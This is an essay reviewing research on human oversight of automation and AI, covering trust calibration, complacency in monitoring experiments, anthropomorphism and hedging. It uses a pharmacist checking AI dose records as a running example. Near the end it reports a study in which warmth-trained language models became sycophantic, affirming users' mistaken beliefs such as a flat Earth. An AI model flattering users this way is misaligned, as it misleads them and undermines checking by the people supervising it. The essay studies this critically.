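Daronnat and colleagues' missile game comes close to testing whether people can make use of an agent's consistent bias. The 30 participants, mostly postgraduates, were 19 to 38 years old. An agent moved the crosshair, but only the participant could fire, and they could take over the aiming at any time. Everyone played alone first, then with the four flawed agents and a perfect one in random order. Each partnership lasted three rounds of 90 seconds, with missiles arriving every four seconds, then every two, then every second. Participants rated their trust in the agent after each round and their workload after each partnership.

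The paper's method section swaps the labels of the good and bad agents. The results show that Alpha and Gamma were the reliable ones. The conference version, *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), supports this because it gives those two agents the smaller scatter.

| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Seconds of manual aiming per round | Workload | Trust (1 to 11) |
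|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Reliable, steady lean (Alpha) | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random errors only (Gamma) | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, steady lean (Beta) | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random errors only (Delta) | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect (Epsilon) | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

Predictability clearly helped with the reliable agents, which had a 70 percent hit rate on their own. Participants raised that rate by about 12 percentage points when the agent leaned, but by only about two when it didn't. They also found the leaning agent less tiring to work with.

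Predictability made little difference to the score when the agents were unreliable, although participants found the leaning agent slightly less demanding. People did no better with either unreliable agent than they did alone. Daronnat and colleagues concede that they set the hit rate so low that participants could hardly see how the agents' errors differed.

The results don't fully match the calculation about the two sights. Participants should have needed to take hold of the crosshair to correct a lean, yet they held it for half as long with the leaning agent. Perhaps they corrected it more quickly because they knew which way to move, or timed their shots better. The researchers also treated the agents in each pair as equally good because a statistical test found no significant difference between them, but that doesn't show they were equal.

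The game provides little evidence about people who only approve finished work. To discourage complacency, Daronnat and colleagues made participants fire every shot themselves, but a pharmacist who approves 40 records can leave the work to the AI.

### Trust and the machine's next move

Participants trusted the leaning agent more than its equally accurate partner, as the psychologist Bonnie Muir's theory of trust would predict. In Prinzel's summary of the theory, a person's trust in a machine changes with experience and at first depends on how predictable the machine's recurrent behaviour is. Later, the user comes to see the machine as dependable, and may finally have faith in it in situations they have never seen. A malfunction lowers the user's trust, but it recovers if nothing else goes wrong, and long periods without failure may make the user a worse monitor.

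John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), probably the most influential paper on the subject, argues that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. In their account, people can base this trust on how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers made it for. Predictable behaviour helps them judge the first two. Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to rely on automation too much, which researchers call misuse, or to reject good advice, which they call disuse.

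By this standard, a higher trust rating isn't an improvement in itself. Participants in the missile game had some reason to trust the leaning agent more, because they did better with it.

A person can also trust a machine about as much as they should and still misjudge what it will do next. Mode confusion happens when a control or display works differently in different modes and the user is wrong about which mode is on. Pilots of early Airbus A320s used one knob to set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. The display showed 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses just under 900 feet per minute, about a quarter of the 3,300 lost in the other mode.

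In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at roughly 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators couldn't establish the cause, but they considered confusion between the two modes one of the most probable explanations. The window was predictable in form, always showing the number in the same place, but the aircraft's action was harder to predict because it depended on a setting the crew had to notice or remember. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that the two settings no longer looked alike.

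### Learning where a system fails

Many AI systems advise a person, who then accepts the advice or does the work herself. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes what she needs to know. Ideally, she would have a mental rule that sorts every input by whether she can trust the system on it. The line between the inputs where she can and those where she can't is the system's error boundary.

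Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a correct answer gains 4 points, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and doing the work by hand gains nothing. Someone who accepts everything averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16, which is zero, the same as doing all the work by hand. With the same system accuracy, she averages 1.6 points if she can recognize half of the errors in advance and does those cases herself, and 3.2 if she can recognize all of them.

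In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested what helps people learn when an AI will fail. Participants played a factory game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. They did better when a short rule involving few features described where the AI failed, and when it failed every time the rule applied rather than only some of the time. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal's group argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

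An update can make a system more accurate and still make what a user has learned about it unreliable. Suppose the pharmacist's system gets 80 cases in 100 right, and she knows which kinds of case these are. She approves them and works out the other 20 herself, so no error gets through. A new version gets 90 right, but six of its ten errors are in the kinds of case she trusts. If she carries on as before, the update causes six wrong doses to reach patients.

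Bansal and colleagues' *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) measures this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here the score would be 74 out of 80, or 92.5 percent. The paper proposes training each new version with an extra penalty for errors the old one did not make. This can reduce accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between the most accurate system and the one its users already understand.

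Users may not notice the change for a long time if nobody announces it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid started at 75 or 90 percent reliability and, in some scenarios, dropped by 5 or 10 points. Small drops may be hard to see because error counts vary by chance. In a shift of 40 records, a system that is right 90 percent of the time makes four errors on average, give or take about two. At 85 percent it averages six, but the 90 percent system could easily make six on any one day, so even a pharmacist who catches every error might not notice the drop.

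### The complacency experiments

A system that never changes avoids that problem, but it may encourage complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. The main evidence that constant performance encourages complacency still comes from two experiments, with 40 participants in all, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993).

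Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the multi-task design in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulator with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. An automatic system handled the third task, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

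In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer away from its normal position. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. When it did not detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the displaced pointer and press a key. If she didn't respond in time, the fault disappeared without any signal that she had missed it.

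Everyone worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks. Until then, its reliability was constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and nine for the others. For the remaining half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

The groups performed much alike at first, but a difference appeared after about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the automation missed. According to *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research program, people with constant automation caught only about 32 percent, although they had caught more than 75 percent when they watched the gauges without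 help. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. This is surprising because the worse automation missed seven malfunctions per block instead of two, which gave participants far more chances to learn that it was unreliable.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many of the 16 malfunctions the automation and its supervisor handle together. If people catch 32 percent of what constant automation misses, the total is about 14.6 with the better version and 11.2 with the worse one. A person working without automation would handle about 12. Variable automation catches 11.5 on average, and a supervisor who finds 80 percent of the rest brings the total to about 15.1. By this estimate, an inattentive supervisor with good automation still does better than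 an attentive person without it. Making good automation worse on purpose to keep the supervisor attentive would raise the total by about half a malfunction per block, but it would leave the supervisor more than twice as many to catch.

### What was constant?

In these experiments, "constant" reliability meant only that the automation caught the same share of malfunctions in each ten-minute block, but the errors themselves were unpredictable. Malfunctions came at irregular intervals and on any of the four gauges, and participants could not tell in advance which ones the automation would miss.

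A fixed format can't explain the difference between the groups either, because both had the same gauges, lights and keys. The variable group watched this unchanging display for two hours and still caught most of the failures, so an identical layout does not by itself make people stop checking.

To test predictable errors, the researchers would have needed another condition, in which the automation always missed faults on, say, the fourth gauge. A participant who learned this could have ignored the other three gauges and watched only that one. She might well have caught nearly everything, as in the missile game, but she would have been unprepared if the automation had then begun to miss faults on the first gauge.

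Parasuraman and colleagues' explanation gives more reason to worry about fixed formats than their data do. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who held that people often form a view of something when they first encounter it and don't reconsider that view when they see it again in the same form. Routine and repetition encourage this habit, and checking 40 uniform records involves both. If Langer was right, such records could make the pharmacist less attentive, even though the experiment didn't show this. Testing it would require varying the format while holding reliability constant, the reverse of the original experiment.

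### Competing work, experience and attention

Complacency seems to depend heavily on having something else to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, the participants caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Prinzel describes an earlier study that found much the same. Its participants, who had no other task, handled simulated air traffic with an automated adviser that failed twice in a two-hour session. They responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second.

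Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research and notes that people who miss automation failures tend to look less at the part of the screen where the failures appear. They have moved their attention to the tasks they have to do themselves. Moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen didn't help in the experiments that tried it.

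Parasuraman and Riley (1997) add that people monitor automation better when it shows its state more clearly. The simulator did this poorly, since the green light stayed on when the automation had missed something.

Shifting attention to other tasks may be sensible if the automation is good and those tasks are urgent. Researchers therefore disagree about what to count as complacency. Some infer it from a missed failure, but a person who checks at a reasonable rate will still sometimes miss one. Others compare how often people check with how often they ideally should, which is fairer but requires working out the ideal rate.

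Experience gives only limited protection against complacency. A study in Morrison's collection compared eight pilots with 12 non-pilots on the same simulator. The pilots caught about 70 percent of the malfunctions by themselves and about 55 percent of those the automation missed. They did better than the non-pilots throughout, but their performance fell in the same way. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also found complacency in both experts and novices when several tasks competed for attention, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

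The review discusses both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of one's own judgement. Instructions and training had not reliably prevented automation bias either. This matters for the pharmacist because her task is more like receiving advice than watching gauges. Each record contains a recommendation, and when she approves it she is deciding to follow it.

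An experiment on this kind of advice suggests that competing work isn't the only cause. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of them, and its information was accurate either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Participants had no other task and up to a minute for each choice. Even so, people with the more reliable aid were prone to accepting its bad advice. Checking the advice took effort, because it meant comparing the aid's figures with a map of hazards, and it would usually have found no error.

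### What keeps supervisors checking?

That experiment also tested a popular remedy, showing people how the system reached its advice. All participants saw the vehicles' final scores, and half also saw which hazards the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed the score. The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered workload. It also stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable aid, but it didn't reduce their acceptance of bad advice from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues point out that the benefit requires at least some checking, and people who have stopped looking will miss the explanation as well as the error. People who review the work of AI agents face a similar difficulty.

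There is better evidence for having people periodically do the work by hand. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports one of the experiments in Morrison's collection, in which 18 people used the flight simulator for 90 minutes. For the first 40 minutes the automation watched the gauges, and people caught about 35 percent of what it missed. Some of them then did the whole job by hand for ten minutes before the automation came back. Afterwards they caught about 62 percent, while the detection rate stayed low in a control group that never took over. Some participants got the manual period automatically and others only if they had been performing badly, and both methods worked about equally well.

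The improvement faded over the following blocks, but a second manual period, half an hour after the first, sustained it. Pilots also benefited. But switching too often seems to hurt performance. In a related experiment, the automation took over the joystick task for two minutes at a time, three to ten times per session. Early results suggested that people did worse the more often control changed hands, though less so when they decided on the changes themselves.

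The equivalent for the pharmacist might be to work out the dose for every tenth patient before she sees the record. This would keep her in practice, and she would notice disagreements without having to look for them. It would also use up some of the time the system was supposed to save. Nobody in these experiments had to approve documents, so any choice of interval is a guess.

Another remedy is to plant errors. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The reasoning is that people are bad at finding what they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

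The gauge experiments give some reason to doubt that planted errors help. Parasuraman and colleagues in effect compared two failures per block with seven, and the extra failures didn't make people more watchful. However, their participants never learned what they had missed, whereas a screener learns at once. Planted errors may work because of this feedback, but feedback isn't always enough. Gegoff and colleagues told participants after each mission whether the aid had been right, and the participants still accepted bad advice.

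*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) also tested planted errors in training directly. In the study, 24 people learned to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked more of the evidence than the others did before following the aid's advice, but still less than they should have. The researchers concluded that the training reduced the risk without removing it.

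All these remedies try to make people check more. Another approach is to make errors more predictable by telling people where to check. Daronnat and colleagues cite an experiment on assessing military threats in which information about an agent's errors helped people calibrate their trust and perform better, as long as there wasn't too much of it. A short note telling the pharmacist that the system often misreads kidney results from one laboratory would probably help more than a general warning to be careful. The note wouldn't help catch errors that nobody has found yet, so a hospital would still need some general checking, and perhaps some planted errors. If it planted wrong doses, it would need a reliable way to withdraw the ones its pharmacists approved.

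## What does a humanlike style do to trust and checking?

A hospital could rewrite its pharmacists' six-field record in a friendlier voice, adding a name and a few reassuring words but leaving every dose unchanged. Experiments with cars, avatars and chatbots suggest that some people would then treat the information differently, although the effect is less consistent than designers or critics tend to assume.

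Some of these experiments asked people how much they trusted a system. Others recorded reliance, meaning whether people followed the system's advice. Only a few recorded whether people could tell good advice from bad, which matters most to a supervisor. A pharmacist might say she trusts the friendlier record more and still check every dose. She might also approve more records without letting more errors through, if the extra ones are correct.

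### Why people see minds in machines

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out an influential theory that anthropomorphism has three causes. The first is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, and they draw on this knowledge when a thing looks or sounds like a person. The second is the wish for company. The third is the wish to understand and predict the things they deal with, which psychologists call effectance motivation.

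Chicago Booth's article on this research, *Are you looking at me*, gives an example of each motive. Lonelier people were more likely to see human traits in Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so its owner has to get up to switch it off. Epley says a driver thinks nothing of a car that starts in the morning, but when it doesn't start, "then you give it a mind".

*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes older evidence for the wish to understand. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes, and all but one viewer described it as a human drama. Heider thought the movements looked chaotic until viewers supplied motives for them. In a later study, people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't control it did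 so more often. Someone who hands a task to an AI agent and watches it work is in much the same position as the people who didn't control the magnet.

Attributing intentions to something can be a sensible way to predict what it will do. In the method the philosopher Daniel Dennett described, an observer assumes that the thing is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The accuracy of the predictions depends on how well the thing fits the assumption of rationality.

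### Unpredictable machines seem more human

In 2010, Waytz, Epley and colleagues published several studies of effectance motivation. In a survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to think of them as having minds. In three experiments, people attributed more of a mind to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. Brain scans also showed that the unpredictable ones produced more activity in regions people use to think about each other's mental states. In another experiment, participants who were paid to predict what a robot would do rated it as more humanlike than other participants did. A supervisor is also paid to predict a machine, so she may be more inclined than a casual user to see a mind in it.

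A further experiment tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies the wish to understand. Participants watched short films of a puppy, a humanoid robot, a moving alarm clock and some animated shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively, then rated how well they understood each one and could predict its behaviour. They gave higher ratings to the two they had written about as if they were human.

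But the researchers measured only how well people felt they could predict these things, not how often they were right. Waytz acknowledges this, and asks whether anyone is more likely to beat a computer at chess by treating it as a person. He also cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people think its trends were more likely to continue, which is a specific forecast that can lose them money.

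Together, the experiments suggest how a supervisor could go wrong. A system's erratic behavior may encourage her to see a mind in it, which may make her feel that she can predict it, though it is no less erratic. If she then decides that its random errors have a purpose, she may start correcting for a pattern that doesn't exist, which made the aim worse in the example of the two sights. This is a conjecture, because no experiment followed the same people through all of these steps. But it fits the results of Schuff and colleagues, whose participants rated a noisy program as no less predictable even though they forecast it less well.

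### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on humanlike features and trust, in which 100 people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features and told them what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and had a woman's recorded voice, which followed almost the same script as the experimenter.

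Participants drove for about six minutes and filled in a questionnaire. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed this accident to be almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. They measured each participant's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked.

People with Iris stayed calmer than people with the unnamed self-driving car, by 0.68 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large difference. They also blamed their car and its makers less, by 0.44 standard deviations. When the researchers combined the calmness measures with the questionnaire, overall trust was 0.48 standard deviations higher for Iris, but the two self-driving cars did not differ significantly on the questionnaire alone.

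The evidence that the name and voice increased trust therefore comes mostly from how people reacted to a crash. A pleasant voice may relax people without changing their opinion of the car's driving. The two signs of calm, heart rate and startle, were also only weakly related (a correlation of 0.28). The two self-driving cars drove identically, so Iris's driving gave people no reason to trust it more. The extra trust isn't necessarily bad, because some people may trust a competent car too little at first.

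The experiment measured supervision only by how much time participants spent looking away from the road. This was under 3 percent in both self-driving cars, which left little room for a difference between them. The drives may also have been too short to produce one. In the gauge experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people took about 20 minutes to become complacent.

### When a humanlike adviser starts to fail

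Ewart de Visser and colleagues' *Almost Human* (2016) reports three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty. The difference largely disappeared when the advisers used humanlike ways of repairing trust.

De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It helps when a good adviser makes an isolated mistake and people would otherwise stop listening. But the advice in these experiments was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were slower to adjust. If the pharmacist's system gets worse after an update, she needs to trust it less.

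In a smaller replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows when the advice changed someone's mind, so the study measured reliance as well as trust. As the recommendations went from always right to always wrong, trust fell somewhat differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. With 60 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

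Summaries of the wider research also disagree. *Talking body*, a paper on the voices and bodies of social agents, cites an analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, in which people trusted humanlike robots moderately more. It also cites an analysis of 108 samples and about 11,000 people that found a positive effect for robots and chatbots that provide services, and mentions one experiment in which a "smiling" voice kept people's trust up despite evidence that the speaker didn't deserve it. By contrast, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results in the few experiments it covered, several of which showed no effect or only a conditional one.

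How trust is measured may explain part of the disagreement. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reviewed studies of automation and concluded that the effect of humanlike features is inconsistent, often small, and usually limited to what people say about their trust, with less change in what they do. For example, participants in an investment game liked robots' realistic faces, but the faces did not change how much money they entrusted to the robots.

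### Voice, "I" and culture

Studies of language models mostly collect people's ratings. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,165 Americans. A simulated chatbot replied either in text or in text with speech, and referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". People who also heard the replies rated the information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings, but in only one of the contexts tested. *Humanizing Machines* cites the experiment as evidence that first-person wording makes a model's output more credible, but leaves out this qualification.

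Experiments outside the United States have since shown that the effect of a humanlike style varies by country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes. Asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 percent the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, although 75 percent had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly.

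The researchers then built more and less humanlike versions of the chatbot and tested them on 2,400 people in six countries. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral and consistent replies. The most humanlike one had a human emoji and a local name, such as Alex in English. It wrote informally and warmly, and asked about the user. To make it more natural, the researchers also deliberately made the form of its replies less predictable by varying their speed and length.

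Participants rated this version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. Changing only the appearance and delivery raised the rating by about 0.20 points, but those changes included the name, emoji and informal tone as well as the uneven timing, so the contribution of the timing is unknown. The researchers write that the humanlike design raised anthropomorphism in every country, but in their separate analyses of each country, the most humanlike version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan.

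Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. They measured trust with a questionnaire and a game in which participants could entrust money to the chatbot. Participants did not find the humanlike version significantly more intelligent or competent than the plain one, which is some reassurance for people who worry that a friendly manner passes for expertise. But participants were chatting about harmless topics and had no errors to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about checking.

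Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also separate competence from human likeness in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Across more than 2,000 interactions, a model's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's thoughts predicted both trust and anthropomorphism, while competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism. A plain system can therefore earn trust by seeming competent, but it can still be wrong.

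### Longer explanations raise confidence

Style can also mislead readers when it isn't especially humanlike. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025), people judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

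One possible reason is that, with human authors, length is a fair clue to effort. A colleague who writes three paragraphs about a dose has probably spent some time on it, but a language model can write three paragraphs about a wrong dose as easily as about a right one.

The researchers compared readers' confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence, taken from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. If a model gives an answer a 60 percent chance of being right and readers give it 80 percent, the calibration gap is 20 points. The researchers also measured the gap between how well readers could distinguish right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's internal confidence did, a test close to error detection. Readers did worse. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's confidence, both gaps shrank. So readers use wording as evidence,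 and it helps them when it reflects the model's actual uncertainty.

### Human cues that help people check

The best evidence that a humanlike style can improve supervision comes from expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

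Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects than first-person doubt, and they were not statistically significant. This counts against a rule that a system should never call itself "I", though it doesn't prove that "I" is better, because the difference between a significant result and a nonsignificant one can be small. Unlike most of the experiments with chatbots, this one measured what people did with wrong advice.

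A system's hedges help a supervisor only if they tend to accompany errors. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. It hedges on 20 answers, and the supervisor checks only those 20. She can catch eight errors if the hedged answers include eight of the wrong ones, but the same amount of checking will catch only two on average if the system hedges at random.

Language models have tended to hedge too little, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) documents. When the chat models it studied did hedge, they often used the first person. "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times among their hedges and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times. A designer who wanted to remove every trace of a human speaker would have to delete or rephrase these hedges, and might remove a warning that the model is uncertain.

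Carter and colleagues tested the same idea with tone of voice. In their experiment, 98 students tried to identify the class and heading of ships seen through a simulated periscope. A system called SAM announced its own answer for each ship. It was right for 48 of the 96 ships and got either the class or the heading wrong for the other 48. Half of the students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and half as a camera lens, and each student heard one of three voices.

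| Voice | When SAM was right | When SAM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Flat throughout | Flat throughout |
| Meaningless inflection | One item rises as in a question and the other falls, at random | The same |
| Meaningful inflection | Both items fall | The wrong item rises and the right one falls |

Students thought the robot and both inflected voices were more humanlike. But the robot's appearance made no detectable difference to their trust, to how accurately they accepted or rejected SAM's advice, or to their confidence in the advice they accepted. The meaningful voice improved all three compared with either of the other voices, including the meaningless voice, which sounded just as human.

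SAM's errors were predictable even without the voice. It was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog, and right half the time in haze. The paper's figures for distance imply that in haze it was right about every near ship and wrong about every far one. A student who worked this out would have known when to reject SAM's advice. The students with less useful voices had the same information on their screens but made poorer use of SAM. A rule that a supervisor has to discover seems to help less than a signal that comes with each answer.

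However, the rising tone in this experiment marked every error and nothing else. No language model has such a reliable signal for its errors. If SAM had sometimes announced a wrong heading in a confident voice, students who had learned to rely on the tone might have missed the error.

### What warmth training does to the model

In most of these experiments, the researchers could change a system's manner while controlling what it said. Developers often can't separate the two, because training a model to write in a certain way may also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured this in five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama.

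They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained the five models on the rewritten replies, then asked each original model and its warm version the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average. Even so, if the medical result applied to the pharmacist's work, it would add three or four wrong records to a shift of 40.

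Warm models also agreed more with users who were mistaken. When a question came with a wrong guess, such as that London is the capital of France, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was also wider when users mentioned feeling sad, at 11.9 points. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells him he is right.

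This kind of error is particularly bad for supervision, because the system and the person checking it are supposed to make different mistakes. If the pharmacist types that a patient's kidneys are probably fine and asks for a dose, the system should point out any test results that show otherwise. If it accepts her assumption instead, its answer repeats her mistake but looks like a second opinion.

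Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold replies, which were the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79 percent of the comparisons. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

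This control makes warmth the likely cause, though the researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. The GPT-4o and Llama versions they used date from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models, and companies with more elaborate training methods may avoid some of the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but they did not test this.

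A developer could easily miss the problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. A hospital that wanted a friendlier system would therefore need to retest it after the change, with questions that include the kinds of wrong guesses its own pharmacists make.

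## Do people prefer output that sounds human?

A hospital would lose little by replacing a friendly record with a plain one if its pharmacists didn't care for the friendly tone. The largest test of whether people like such a tone found a slight preference against it, contrary to what designers have mostly assumed, but the result is weaker and harder to interpret than it first appears.

### Scoring a text for human tone

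Cheng and colleagues wanted to know whether people pick humanlike answers when given a choice. Researchers and companies had already collected hundreds of thousands of such choices, but that was too many answers to score by hand. Cheng and colleagues' automatic measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how probable a piece of text is.

GPT-2 estimates how probable the text is after "he said" or "she said", and how probable it is after "it said". HumT is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. A positive score means the text sounds more like a person, and a negative score means it sounds more like a thing.

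A text's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after "he said" or "she said" and its probability after "it said". If "Hello!" is three times as probable after "he said" or "she said", it scores the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If a line of code is half as probable, it scores the logarithm of 0.5, or about -0.7. A text that is equally probable after either scores zero. The ratios of 3 and 0.5 are invented, but "Hello!" does score above zero and code below it.

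The word "I" and expressions of warmth tend to raise the score, while numbers, long words and long sentences lower it. Four students who knew the project judged samples of text. They largely agreed on which texts sounded human, and those texts had higher scores on average. But HumT uses only the first 300 characters, so the score for a long answer about Levaquin would reflect the "Oh, hey!" at the start but not the "Got any other questions?" at the end.

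### A small gap in five datasets

Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples for how human they sounded. In all five datasets, preferred answers scored lower on average than rejected answers to the same prompts.

| Dataset | Who chose | What they chose between | HumT of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Answers from 21 models | 4% lower |
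| SHP | Reddit users | Replies written by people | 2% lower |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | Answers from more than 20 models | 1% lower |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | Answers from early Anthropic models | 1% lower |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Answers from various models | 1% lower |

Only three of the five datasets contain people's choices between language model answers. The other two are SHP, where people wrote the replies, and UltraFeedback, where a model did the rating.

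The paper's worked example for PRISM almost certainly swaps two averages. It gives 0.08 for the preferred answers and 0.04 for the rejected ones, then concludes that the preferred answers were 4 percent less humanlike. But a higher score means a more humanlike text, and the paper's charts show the preferred answers scoring lower. With the averages switched, the ratio is e^0.04 / e^0.08, or about 0.96, so the conclusion stands.

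In one collection, ChatGPT's answers scored about 4 percent lower than people's answers to the same questions, which is not a trivial gap on this scale. But the figure compares average scores, so we can't tell from it how often people preferred the plainer answer. They might nearly always have preferred a slightly plainer answer, or they might usually have been indifferent and occasionally rejected a very chatty one.

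The gap also varied by topic. In PRISM, preferred answers about elections and political parties were 5 percent less humanlike. For greetings, preferred answers were 3 percent more humanlike, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Differences in age, gender, race or experience with language models did not explain the preferences.

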